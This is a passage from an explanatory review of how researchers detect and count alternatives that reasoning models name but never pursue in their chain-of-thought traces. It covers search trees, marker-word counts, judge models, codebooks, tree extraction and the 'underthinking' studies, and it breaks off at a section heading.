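# Unexplored alternatives in chain-of-thought reasoning and what they show about how models search

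## What is an unexplored alternative in a reasoning trace?

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out a long stretch of working before it answers. Researchers call this working a chain of thought, or trace. OpenAI released an early reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. A trace on a hard mathematics problem can run to thousands of tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes), and it rarely goes straight to the answer. The model starts on one approach, checks a step, stops and brings up something else. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of R1's traces, found that the words "wait" and "alternatively" often mark such reconsideration.

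An alternative is any approach, hypothesis or candidate answer that differs from the one the model is pursuing at the time. It is unexplored if the model mentions it in the trace but neither develops it to a result nor refutes it. For example, a model might write "we could also try induction" and then never mention induction again. The text alone seldom shows whether this reflects carelessness or good judgement.

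Studying such remarks requires the full trace, which many models don't provide. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) held a tournament of the board game four-in-a-row among 27 models but could analyse the reasoning of only 14, because proprietary models return summaries that omit intermediate steps. Most evidence on dropped alternatives therefore comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Many of these models date from 2025 and are much less capable than the strongest systems of late 2026.

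### Search trees

Computer scientists usually represent work that moves among several possibilities as a search tree. In the number puzzle 24, for example, the player must use each of four given numbers exactly once and combine them by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division to make 24. The starting position is the root of the tree. Each step, such as replacing an 8 and a 4 with their product 32, leads to a new position, or node, with one number fewer. A node with nothing below it is a leaf. *Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024), which uses a generalised version of the puzzle, gives the number of possible steps at a node as the number of pairs of numbers times the four operations. Four numbers therefore allow 24 first steps, then 12, then 4, which makes 1,152 complete paths.

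A branch is everything that follows from one step. In a trace, it is all the text that develops one alternative, even if that text is scattered. Breadth is the number of alternatives the solver considers at one point, and depth is how many steps ahead it follows each one. A breadth-first search looks at every node on one level before moving to the next. A depth-first search follows one branch to its end and then backtracks, meaning it returns to an earlier node to try something else.

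Few solvers need to visit all 1,152 paths. Pruning means dropping an alternative because a quick assessment suggests that it will fail. In *Tree of Thoughts* (2023), which used the same puzzle, an outside program prompted a language model to rate each partial solution as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", partly by whether the remaining numbers looked too big or too small to reach 24. The program kept the best five candidates at each step and never developed the rest. These ratings are guesses, so the program can drop a partial solution that would have worked. The alpha–beta method in chess programs is safer because it drops a move only after proving it no better than another. The program therefore chooses the same move as it would have without pruning.

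All of this can take place in plain text. Gandhi and colleagues wrote out simple programs' searches as strings, including dead ends and backtracking, and trained a 250-million-parameter model on 500,000 of them. It solved 51% of new problems, compared with 26% for the same kind of model trained only on optimal solutions. They chose to leave the pruning, and the estimates behind it, out of the text. A position could therefore disappear from the string without explanation, even though the program had used an estimate to prune it. Similarly, when a reasoning model's trace doesn't explain why an option was dropped, that is weak evidence that the model had no grounds for dropping it.

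### What can happen to an alternative

Here is an invented trace, far shorter than a real one, for the numbers 4, 7, 8 and 8:

> 8 × 4 = 32, minus 8 is 24, but the 7 is left over. Alternatively, 7 × 4 = 28, and I would need a 4. Or 8 ÷ 8 = 1. Maybe add them all: 27. Back to 8 ÷ 8 = 1: 7 − 1 = 6, 6 × 4 = 24.

| Line | Fate |
|---|---|
| 8 × 4 = 32, 32 − 8 = 24 | Completed and failed, because the 7 goes unused |
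| 7 × 4 = 28 | Named and left |
| 8 ÷ 8 = 1 | Left and resumed, then completed and adopted |
| 4 + 7 + 8 + 8 = 27 | Completed and failed |

Only 7 × 4 = 28 is an unexplored alternative. The model writes that it would need a 4 but never checks whether the two remaining eights can make one. They cannot, because 8 + 8 is 16, 8 − 8 is 0, 8 × 8 is 64 and 8 ÷ 8 is 1. Using the eights one at a time also fails, so no path from 28 reaches 24. The model therefore missed no solution by dropping this line, but a count of dropped alternatives should still include it.

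The count also depends on where the reader stops. Someone who stopped after "27" would find two unexplored alternatives, 7 × 4, which can't lead to a solution, and 8 ÷ 8, which is the first step of a correct one.

The opening line could still have led to a solution. Subtracting 8 from 32 was a mistake because it left the 7 unused, but the step before it was sound, since 7 × 8 = 56 and 56 − 32 = 24. The model only needed to go back one step, but it went back to the four original numbers. The product 7 × 8 never appears in the trace, so counting named alternatives would miss this one.

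Researchers who turn real traces into trees need a way to record lines that simply stop. Chen and colleagues record a move that the model names without looking further ahead as a leaf directly below the root. If the model also considers two replies by the opponent, the move gets two nodes beneath it. *TsuGO* (Bai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses life-and-death problems from the board game Go and labels the end of every branch as win, lose or, if the model never resolves it, undetermined. It records each switch between candidates as a jump, and counts the jump as backtracking only if the model has visited the second candidate before. By that rule, the return to 8 ÷ 8 in the invented trace is backtracking, and the switch from 32 to 7 × 4 is an ordinary jump.

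### Whether models search inside their traces

A trace can fit into a tree even if the process that produced it doesn't work like tree search. In *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (January 2025), Xiang, Snell and colleagues argued that published solutions to hard problems leave out the search that produced them. Their example is the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. Its solution takes a few sentences, but only a handful of more than 600 participants found it. Most of the others tried standard tools such as convex hulls, which led nowhere. The solution is easy to find online, but hardly anyone has written down how the convex hull arguments fail. Xiang and colleagues called the missing process Meta Chain-of-Thought and proposed training models to write it out. They noted that a model can carry out any tree search in language if it can end an attempt early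 and return to any earlier state. When a model ends an attempt early and never returns to it, it leaves an unexplored alternative.

Xiang and colleagues also compared traces from o1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and Alibaba's QwQ on one mathematics problem. The o1 trace jumped between lines of thought, kept returning to the same points and repeated itself, much like text the researchers had produced by running a tree search with an ordinary model. R1's trace flowed more smoothly and contained many checks. Gemini tended to attempt a whole solution and then start over. One problem is weak evidence, and the researchers did not claim that any of these models runs a tree search when it answers. They guessed that developers had put examples of search into the training data.

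DeepSeek's own account, from the same month, is evidence against that guess as a general explanation. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a precursor, R1-Zero, that went straight from general pre-training to reinforcement learning, without training on worked examples. The company rewarded correct final answers and the proper format, and did not otherwise constrain the reasoning. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew longer, and it began to verify its work and explore alternative approaches within a response. A model can evidently acquire this behaviour without being taught to search, although its pre-training text may well have included people trying one approach after another.

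The dispute continued in 2026. Chen and colleagues describe one camp that holds that a system producing text piece by piece cannot support systematic search and backtracking, and another that points to success on tasks that seem to require planning. They criticize both camps for arguing from outcomes and seldom examining how the reasoning is structured.

Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, instead studied when search within a trace would help. Suppose a solution takes $n$ steps and the model gets each one right with probability at most $p < 1$. A single attempt then succeeds with probability at most $p^n$, which shrinks exponentially as $n$ grows. Further attempts help greatly if the model can find the earliest wrong step, because ruling out that step rules out every attempt that continues from it. The number of attempts required then grows only polynomially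 with $n$. If the model can spot errors only in the second half of its attempts, its chance of choosing the right first step may be no better after $2^{n/2}$ failures than it was at the start. In the invented trace, the subtraction caused the failure, but the model discarded the multiplication too, in effect treating it as the wrong step.

### Four readings

When a reasoning trace contains an alternative that the model never developed, the cause may be shallow search, in which the model abandons good lines of reasoning before they can reach a result. If so, the dropped alternatives should often be sound, and making the model finish them should improve its answers. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) called this behaviour underthinking in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* and reported it in two open models, QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1.

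Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, calculated how overlooking branches lowers a solver's chance of success. In their model, a solver explores a tree of depth $d$ that forks in two at every node and contains $m$ solutions. If the solver keeps both branches under consideration at each fork with probability $q$, it finds a solution with probability $1-(1-q^{d-1})^m$. With a single solution and $q = 0.9$, this probability is 73% at depth 4 and 14% at depth 20, so the same omission rate does much more harm on long problems than on short ones. Poor search can also involve repetition. Lu and colleagues print two traces, one from QwQ-32B and one from Claude Sonnet 3.7, on making 24 from 12, 13, 2 and 8. One trace repeats the same attempts about 90 times until the token budget runs out, although 8 × (2 + 13 − 12) is a solution.

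If the model is instead pruning sensibly, most dropped alternatives should be bad, like the line at 28, and finishing them should waste effort. But finding that most are bad would not establish that the model prunes sensibly. Wang and colleagues point out that a model may switch often because it does not understand the problem and tries various approaches, none of which would work. The dropped lines would then be bad even though the model used no judgement in dropping them. A better test is whether the lines a model drops are worse than the ones it keeps.

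How often a model switches is a poor way to tell the two readings apart, and proposals for reducing underthinking have come to reflect this. *SmartSwitch* (2025) treats switching as useful but harmful when it comes too early. *SteadyThought* (October 2026) criticizes earlier methods for suppressing switches indiscriminately and discourages only some switches.

In post-hoc reasoning, the model has in effect settled on its answer before it names the alternatives, and the text supports that answer without producing it. The quality of the dropped alternatives therefore hardly affects the answer. If the reasoning is post-hoc, researchers should be able to recover the final answer from an early point in the trace. They can test this by forced answering, which means cutting the trace short and making the model answer at once, or with a probe, a small classifier trained to read information such as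 the coming answer from the model's internal activations.

The remaining interpretation is that the alternative is only a habit of wording. A model may write "alternatively" because the word is common in its training text, in which case the number of alternatives should depend more on that text than on the problem. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) reports that backtracking in Qwen3-8B, a small open model, fell from 11.9 instances per 1,000 tokens to 0.27 after training on another model's text, which contained 0.23. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025), "alternatively" was frequent in a model that had learned from another model's traces and nearly absent from one trained by reinforcement learning alone. A model that picked up the word from its training text may still go on to try the approach it introduces, and neither result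 rules that out. For this reason, Wang and colleagues had their judge model separate real changes of thought from stylistic patterns.

Each reading can be right for some traces and wrong for others. Even the invented trace, which is only a few lines long, contains a harmless omission at 28 right after a harmful one at 32. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) found that R1's final answer was often recoverable almost from the start on MMLU, a test made up largely of recall questions, but became recoverable only gradually on the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond. So the same "alternatively" could appear after R1 has settled on an answer in an MMLU trace and before it has done so in a GPQA trace.

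## How are mentioned and unexplored alternatives counted?

Researchers have to locate alternatives in the traces before they can find out why models drop them. Some search for marker words. Others have a language model judge which passages change direction, label passages against a written codebook, or convert the whole trace into a tree. Most of these methods were designed to measure something related, such as backtracking, so they may not count an unexplored alternative.

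### Marker words

The simplest method is to count matches against a list of words. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) counted "but", "wait", "however", "alternatively", "not sure", "going back", "backtrack", "trace back" and two spellings of "hmm". On every model and benchmark tested, correct traces contained fewer of these markers than incorrect ones. But words like "however" appear in any argument, and longer traces have more room for all of these markers, so the researchers also ran a comparison that controlled for length.

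Studies use different lists of phrases. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* separates reversal phrases, such as "wait" and "scratch that", from branching phrases, such as "alternatively" and "another option". "Wait" accounted for 87% of the reversal matches. Neither list includes "maybe", which *Aha-Flow Distillation* (2026) treats as a sign that the model is breaking off its line of reasoning. The chemistry researchers fixed their lists before generating the texts they compared, but had not checked the matches against hand labels. They call the result a surface measure and use it only to compare conditions.

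Counting these words can greatly overstate the number of unexplored alternatives. *ReJump* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) prints DeepSeek-R1's attempt to make 24 from 2, 8, 10 and 10, which contains "alternatively" four times, but none of the four introduces an unexplored alternative. Two introduce attempts that R1 works through to a wrong total, and another introduces a division by zero, which R1 rejects. The fourth introduces the solution, 8 × (2 + 10 ÷ 10). Counting can just as easily miss an alternative, because a model can bring up a new approach with a plain "or", which is on none of these lists.

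*Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared keyword labels with labels from three language models, GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each labeller sorted single steps into reflection, backtracking or "others", and every pair of labellers agreed on more than 85% of steps. This doesn't show that they detect reflection or backtracking reliably, because if nine steps in ten are "others", a labeller that gives every step that label still agrees with a perfect one 90% of the time. The models also received only one step at a time, so they had no way to detect whether the trace later returned to an idea.

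### Language models as judges

A judge model can read the words in context. The researcher gives it a definition and all or part of the trace, then asks for a yes or no, a number, or a list of steps.

The count depends heavily on the definition. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) counts a shift in reasoning only if the trace contains an explicit cue such as "wait" or "hold on", and its program rejects any shift the judge reports without one. The judge can therefore remove false alarms from a word search but can't add shifts that the search missed. The judge also gives one verdict per trace, so a trace with one shift scores the same as a trace with forty.

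*Prior Prompt Engineering for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses a judge to count the times a model finds that a path won't work and explicitly goes back to try another. This count suits research on error correction, but it leaves out most unexplored alternatives because it excludes ideas that a model drops without refuting them.

Judges can also sort events by how much they change. *ReasonOps* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to classify 1,294 backtracking events in traces on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Claude classed 85.4% as local, meaning that the reasoning model rechecked one calculation or claim and kept its method. Another 12.8% reopened part of the problem, and only 1.6% abandoned the current strategy or proposed to replace it. The split was almost the same for 192 events in which the reasoning model put forward a hypothesis. Counting every "wait" as a new approach will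 therefore probably overstate the amount of search several times over.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, checked their judge against people in more detail. They studied how easily weaker models can follow a stronger model's reasoning, and they regarded frequent backtracking as an obstacle. Twelve open models produced 84,396 traces on competition mathematics, GPQA and questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, listed the steps where each trace revised or abandoned an approach. They told it to ignore minor arithmetic corrections.

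Two people then annotated 60 of the traces, 20 of them in common. Roytburg and her colleagues' main check was rank correlation, which is 1 when two annotators put the traces in the same order from least to most backtracking. The two people reached 0.91 with each other, and the judge reached 0.717 with the people. The researchers also used Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

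Here $p_o$ is the share of cases in which the labels match and $p_e$ is the share that would match by chance. Kappa was 0.712 for whether a trace contained any backtracking, but only 0.234 for the exact number of backtracking steps.

Roytburg and colleagues illustrate the difficulty by asking whether four suggestions in a row count as four backtracks, one or none. Unexplored alternatives are also likely to occur in such a string of suggestions. The researchers' judge can support a ranking of models, but not a claim that a particular trace contains seven dropped approaches. In the ranking, QwQ-32B backtracked most and Gemma-3-12B least, and the order hardly changed when the researchers combined the judge's counts with those of two other Gemini models.

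### Codebooks

A codebook is a written set of categories with rules for what belongs in each. To build one, researchers usually read a sample of traces, name the behaviours they find, merge the names into categories and then test whether two people label new traces alike. For *A Study on Thinking Patterns of Large Reasoning Models in Code Generation* (2025), two experienced programmers did this with 725 traces from five models. Their agreement on the 425 traces set aside for testing, measured by kappa, was 0.7054. Some traces didn't fit the categories, so the team added a category.

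Language models can apply a codebook to far more text than human coders can. In *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 3,376 traces from two 2025 models, R1-0528 and the much smaller R1-Qwen3-8B. Two people relabelled a random sample, and their agreement with the models' labels had a kappa of 0.816. Agreement figures like this one cover all the categories together, so they don't show how well people or models recognised a dropped alternative.

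The size of the labelled passage also affects the count. *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (2026) splits traces at blank lines and gives each segment one label for its main behaviour. If a paragraph contains six lines of algebra and ends with "or we could use induction", the label will describe the algebra, and the mention of induction won't be counted. The researchers tested agreement on 92 segments from 8 traces, about 12 per trace. The main study labelled 3,943 segments from 104 traces, about 38 per trace, so the agreement test covered much shorter reasoning.

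In *CEDAR-GRPO*, Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) trained small models to reason from observations to the best explanation, to see whether training changed the traces as well as the answers. One of their measures, branchiness, counts the passages in which a model explores several distinct explanations for the same observation. The explanations must differ in substance, for instance in the cause they propose. The codebook excludes procedural trial and error. It also excludes alternatives that the model mentions briefly and immediately rejects, so it leaves out the unexplored alternatives that this report covers.

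Suppose a model diagnosing a patient writes "could be migraine, but no" and moves on to meningitis. The remark doesn't add to branchiness, because the model didn't explore migraine. The codebook separately counts eliminating rival explanations, but only when the model gives a reason based on the evidence. It counts backtracking only when the model recognises a flaw or changes course. The trace could therefore mention migraine without adding to any of the three counts.

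Salimi and colleagues applied the codebook to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on R1's output, and averaged the results over ten sets of problems:

| Model version | Branchiness per trace | Backtracking per trace |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 1.22 | 0.69 |
| Trained to give correct answers | 1.16 | 0.93 |
| Also trained to use the evidence | 1.53 | 1.09 |

Training on correct answers alone made the model's search slightly narrower by one measure and more active by the other. Brief mentions could have become more or less common without affecting branchiness. Gemini 3 Flash did all the labelling, and Salimi and colleagues acknowledge that human evaluation would strengthen their conclusions. The scores are counts per trace, so a change in trace length could account for part of the difference.

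### Trees

A tree records where each idea began and how far the model took it. Zeng and colleagues use a tree with two layers. In the tree layer, each node is a partial solution, linked to the earlier one it depends on. The jump layer lists the nodes in the order the model visited them and labels each move as calculation, verification or backtracking. Gemini 2.5 Pro generates the tree from the problem and the trace, then generates the list of moves from the problem, the trace and the tree.

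The researchers calculate six measures from the result. The solution count is the closest to a count of alternatives. It is the number of leaves in the tree, including incomplete ones, so it counts both attempts the model finished and attempts it dropped.

Jump distance measures how far apart successive attempts are. If the model reaches leaves $v_1, \ldots, v_M$ by calculation, in that order, and $d$ is the number of lines on the path between two nodes, then

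$$d_{\text{jump}} = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{j=1}^{M-1} d(v_j, v_{j+1}).$$

Jump distance is short when a model changes only the last step of each attempt and long when it keeps starting from the beginning. The forgetting rate is the share of traces in which the model reaches the same leaf by calculation more than once, not counting returns to check it. The other three measures are the share of attempts that are correct, the share of moves that are verification, and the share of attempts that come after the first correct one.

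The invented trace on 4, 7, 8 and 8 has a solution count of 4 because it has four leaves: 8 × 4 − 8, 7 × 4, the sum of all four numbers, and the solution (7 − 8 ÷ 8) × 4. The distances between successive leaves are 3, 2 and 4, so the jump distance, which is their average, is 3. If the extractor breaks the sum into three separate additions, that leaf moves two levels down and the jump distance rises to about 4.3, although the trace and the solution count are unchanged. The return to 8 ÷ 8 doesn't count as forgetting, because that node has others beneath it and so is not a leaf.

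#### How accurate the trees are

Zeng and colleagues report a similarity of about 0.94 between extracted and correct trees on the 24 puzzle. They calculated it as

$$\mathrm{Sim}_T = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{TED}(T,T')}{\max(|V|,|V'|)},$$

where TED is the smallest number of nodes that must be inserted or deleted to turn one tree into the other, and $|V|$ and $|V'|$ are the numbers of nodes. The formula compares shapes and ignores what the nodes contain. In a tree of 20 nodes, a score of 0.94 corresponds to roughly one node too many or too few.

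The traces in this test were also artificial. The researchers designed 82 trees, had Gemini 2.5 Pro write reasoning to match them, corrected the text by hand and gave it back to Gemini 2.5 Pro for extraction. Real traces are likely to be messier. Even on these artificial traces, the extracted solution count was off by 0.62 on average, compared with 2.12 when the researchers asked Gemini for the number directly.

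They did use real traces for MATH-500, a set of 500 competition math problems. People judged a single extraction correct for 81% of R1's traces and 80% of QwQ-32B's. With three extractions per trace, at least one was correct for 90% of R1's traces and 94% of QwQ-32B's, but someone still has to pick the correct one.

Trees from other extractors can also be similar to human annotations without matching them exactly. In Chen and colleagues' study of four-in-a-row, the extracted trees had a similarity of 0.956 with human annotation, but only 75.0% matched exactly. The typical mismatch was a single node, and a dropped alternative may be only one node. Bai and colleagues had people check 300 of their Go trees, and 96% had a structure sound enough for the measures used. The characteristic error was merging or splitting a branch that the model had revisited, which can hide a dropped line or create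 one that never existed.

*Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) turns traces into graphs rather than trees, so a step can depend on several earlier ones. The method labels pairs of steps, which makes long traces difficult because 200 steps form 19,900 pairs. The graph also depends on how a program first divided the text into steps.

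#### What ReJump found

Zeng and colleagues compared five models from 2025: DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B, xAI's Grok 3 Mini Beta, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. R1 and Grok had similar accuracy, but R1 tried more solutions and made longer jumps between them, and Grok got a larger share of its solutions right.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet explored the fewest alternatives and was among the least accurate models, but Zeng and colleagues had limited it to 1,048 tokens to save money. With 10,000 tokens, it solved every Game of 24 puzzle, so its low count may reflect the token limit more than the model.

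They also compared R1 and QwQ-32B with the ordinary models their developers built them from. On the 24 puzzle, the reasoning models got about the same share of attempts right but solved more puzzles because they made more attempts. Wide search was not always useful, however. The researchers generated three answers per problem and tested ways of choosing one. On the 24 puzzle, choosing the answer with the longest jump distance gave QwQ-32B an accuracy of 82%, compared with 76% for a majority vote. On simplified sudoku, choosing the answer with the shortest jump distance gave Grok an accuracy of 96%, compared with 91% for a majority vote.

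Training affected the measures too. Jumps became longer when reinforcement learning improved Qwen3-1.7B on the 24 puzzle, but shorter when it improved Qwen3-8B on MATH-500. A model distilled from R1 moved closer to R1's pattern of calculating, checking and backtracking, but distillation often lowered the share of correct attempts.

All five models had much lower solution counts on MATH-500 than on the 24 puzzle. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to mathematics problems having only one or two valid routes, but they also gave the extractor different instructions for the two tasks. On MATH-500, it had to filter out descriptions of strategy and start a new branch only when the model gave up one method for another, so a remark such as "we could also try induction" would not add a node. On the 24 puzzle, a bare calculation such as 7 × 4 = 28 becomes a leaf. This difference would lower the MATH-500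 count even if the models had mentioned alternatives equally often on both tasks.

*Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) uses yet another rule. It keeps a short check as a leaf, which widens the tree, if the passage contains some working or verification. A passage that only mentions an idea does not become a leaf.

### One trace, many totals

The invented trace is short enough for a person to apply each rule by hand:

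| Procedure | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| The word "alternatively" | 1 | 7 × 4 |
| The list in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* | 2 | "but" and "alternatively" |
| "Wait", "hmm" and "maybe", from *Aha-Flow Distillation* | 1 | The sum, 27 |
| Failure followed by a new attempt, from *Prior Prompt Engineering for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* | 2 | The moves away from 32 − 8 and from 27 |
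| Backtracking, from Roytburg and colleagues | 1, 2 or 4 | The final return, plus the three suggestions before it as none, one or three |
| One label per paragraph, from *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* | 1 | The whole trace |
| Branchiness, from Salimi and colleagues | 0 | Nothing, because this is trial and error |
| Solution count, from Zeng and colleagues | 4 | Every leaf |
| Alternatives neither developed nor refuted | 1 | 7 × 4 |

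Two word counts can give the same total while counting different things. Counting "alternatively" and counting "maybe" both give 1, but "alternatively" marks the line that the model dropped, while "maybe" marks a line that it finished. Even the match between "alternatively" and the dropped line is luck. If the model had written "or" before 7 × 4 and "alternatively" before 8 ÷ 8, the count of "alternatively" would still be 1, but the word would mark the first step of the solution.

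### Hidden and shortened traces

In 2025, Zeng and colleagues could read Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces but not those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they used as their extractor. Roytburg and colleagues left out GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash because the developers provided only summaries of these models' reasoning. *Capable yet Parsimonious*, from September 2026, still treats frontier models' reasoning as hidden text that researchers have to extract.

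A summary is especially bad for counting dropped alternatives, because it is likely to omit whatever didn't contribute to the answer. The invented trace might be summarized as "I tried several combinations and found that (7 − 8 ÷ 8) × 4 works", which is accurate but leaves out the 28. Bai and colleagues therefore don't try to reconstruct hidden search from a summary. A researcher also can't fairly compare an open model's full trace with a closed model's summary, since the open model will seem to drop far more alternatives.

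Full traces can also be incomplete. Roytburg and colleagues stopped generation at 8,192 tokens, and *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* shortens long traces before the judge reads them. Either cut can make a line of reasoning look abandoned when the model later resumed it or would have done so.

### What a count needs to report

For a count to be usable, researchers have to state the unit, since counting words, sentences, paragraphs or branches gives different totals. They also have to say how much work makes an alternative explored. The invented trace has no unexplored alternatives if one calculation is enough, but it has one if the model must reach a result or a refutation.

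Researchers should wait until a trace ends to classify its branches, since the model may return to a branch it had left, as it does with 8 ÷ 8. Traces that hit a token limit stop before the model has finished, so researchers should report them separately.

The judge's accuracy should be measured on the dropped alternatives themselves, by how often it misses them and how often it invents them. A similarity score for whole trees or a kappa for a dozen categories gives little information about either error rate. Both rates need to be measured on real traces, including long ones, because Chen and colleagues found their largest disagreements in the longest traces.

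Finally, the choice of denominator can reverse a comparison. Suppose one model names ten alternatives in 10,000 tokens and drops five, while another names two in 1,000 tokens and drops one. The first drops five times as many per trace, the second drops twice as many per 1,000 tokens, and both drop half of the alternatives they name.

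## How often do models drop alternatives, and how often was a dropped one sound?

The term underthinking dates from January 2025, when Wang and colleagues measured how often open reasoning models changed approach. They tested QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500, the 198 science questions of GPQA-Diamond and the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME. For some comparisons they added R1-Preview, an earlier version of R1, and 60 older AIME problems. A judge model split each response into thoughts, which are stretches of text that each pursue one approach.

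On the 2024 AIME, wrong answers contained on average 418% more thought switches than correct ones and 225% more tokens. Much of the extra switching came with the extra length, but wrong answers still had about 1.6 times as many switches per token. Two ordinary models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-Math-72B, showed no significant difference in length between right and wrong answers.

These averages compare answers to different problems. A model gives most of its wrong answers on hard problems, and Wang and colleagues found that all their models produced more thoughts as MATH-500 problems got harder. Difficulty could therefore cause both the switching and the errors, even if switching did no harm. A fairer comparison would use problems that a model solves only sometimes and check whether its failed attempts contain more switches.

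A later count has the same weakness. In *Know When to Stop*, Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) counted phrases such as "let me try another way" in traces from small open models and found them 4.1 to 4.3 times as common in incorrect traces. Of the six warning signs they studied, this one predicted failure best. For two of the others, repeated calculations and self-contradictions, they compared traces of similar length, and incorrect traces still contained more of both. But their list of phrases also includes "this approach is wrong", which a model may write after dropping an approach for good reason. Researchers have to examine the dropped approaches themselves to find out whether they were sound.

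### How judges assessed dropped thoughts

Wang and colleagues gave each thought from the wrong answers, along with the problem and its correct answer, to two judge models distilled from R1, one with 70 billion parameters and one with 32 billion. If a judge found that the approach could lead to the correct answer, it had to carry the approach through to the end without changing course. If not, or if it was unsure, it had to write "None". It then rated its confidence out of 2. The researchers counted a thought as correct if at least one judge gave it a 2.

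By this rule, over 70% of the wrong answers contained at least one correct thought. The main example is a problem with two equations that resemble those of ellipses centred at (0, 0) and (20, 11). QwQ-32B-Preview identified this resemblance and set the two expressions equal, which was a workable start. It dropped this approach after 411 tokens, went through 24 more thoughts and ended with a guess.

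The underthinking score measures how much of a wrong answer comes after its first correct thought:

$$u = 1 - \frac{C}{T}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the wrong answer, and $C$ is the number of tokens up to the end of its first correct thought. If an answer has no correct thought, $C$ equals $T$ and the answer scores 0. A model's score on a test set is the average of $u$ over all its wrong answers. For the ellipse answer, $T$ is 7,681 and $C$ is 411, so it scores 1 − 411/7681 = 0.946, which means almost 95% of the text came after the thought that could have solved the problem.

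The score depends only on where the first correct thought ends. The answer would still score 0.946 if QwQ had dropped ten more sound ideas in the remaining 7,270 tokens. It would also score 0.946 if QwQ had later returned to the ellipses, finished the algebra and made a mistake in the last line, which would hardly count as underthinking.

Multiplied by 100, the average scores were as follows:

| Test set | QwQ-32B-Preview | R1-Preview | R1 |
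|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, hardest level | 58.2 | 61.5 | 65.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 48.3 | Not tested | 58.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 65.0 | 75.7 | 37.0 |

R1 was the most accurate model on all three sets, yet it had the highest score on two of them. The score covers only wrong answers, so a stronger model is scored on the harder problems it still fails. Some averages also come from very few answers. R1 solved 73.3% of the 30 AIME problems, so its score of 37.0 is an average over only eight wrong answers. In a larger run with 32 responses per problem, Wang and colleagues counted correct responses as 0, and R1 averaged 14.6 on the AIME, compared with 40.6 for QwQ.

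### Weaknesses of the 70% figure

Unlike the original model, the judges had the correct answer. Suppose a model writes that two curves are ellipses and stops there. A judge that has the answer can work backwards to find the missing step, then count the thought as leading to a solution even though the judge supplied that step. The thought was sound in the sense that it could lead to a solution, but the model might never have reached it.

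Wang and colleagues checked the judges on the final thoughts in 90 of QwQ's responses to AIME problems. The judges were right about 82.9% of the 35 correct thoughts and 81.8% of the 55 incorrect ones. They may well be less accurate on thoughts that the model dropped halfway. A final thought normally states an answer, which a judge can often compare with the correct one, but a dropped thought usually has no answer to compare.

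Even an accuracy of 82% causes trouble when a response contains many thoughts. In the check, the judges approved 18.2% of the incorrect thoughts. If such errors were independent, the chance of approving at least one of $n$ hopeless thoughts would be

$$1 - 0.818^n,$$

which is 70% for six thoughts and over 99% for 25, the number in the ellipse response. Errors about the same problem probably tend to occur together, which would lower these figures. Still, responses with only six bad thoughts each could produce the 70% result without containing a single good one.

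Wang and colleagues also report that in more than half of these responses, over 10% of the thoughts were correct. This result is also inconclusive, because the judges' false-approval rate was higher than 10%. The ellipse example shows that models sometimes drop a workable idea, but the 70% figure is a poor guide to how often they do.

### Making the same model finish its thoughts

*SteadyThought* (October 2026) assesses a model's thoughts without an outside judge. The researchers gave a model a question and one of its own thoughts, then made it continue to an answer while they suppressed words that often introduce a switch, such as "wait", "but" and "alternatively". They kept the thought if the answer was correct. They tested four open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on olympiad-style mathematics problems of varying difficulty.

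*SteadyThought* kept between 11.6% and 13.8% of thoughts after removing overly long cases. These are shares of thoughts, so they can't be compared directly with Wang and colleagues' 70%, which is a share of responses. Each response in *SteadyThought* supplied 1.67 to 1.95 usable thoughts on average, which implies that a typical response contained 12 to 17 thoughts. If 12% of thoughts are sound and the sound ones are scattered at random, 83% of responses with 14 thoughts will contain at least one.

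The method can miss sound thoughts. The list of suppressed words includes "check" and "verify", so a model has little chance to correct a mistake. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated about 8% of a sample of the discarded thoughts as potentially viable.

The method can also overcount sound alternatives that were dropped. It counts a thought even if the model had already reached the right answer in it and moved on only to double-check. The model also sees the whole question when it continues from a thought, so it may solve the problem regardless of what the thought contains. Comparing these results with continuations from the question alone would show how much the thought contributed.

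### Calculating whether a solution was still reachable

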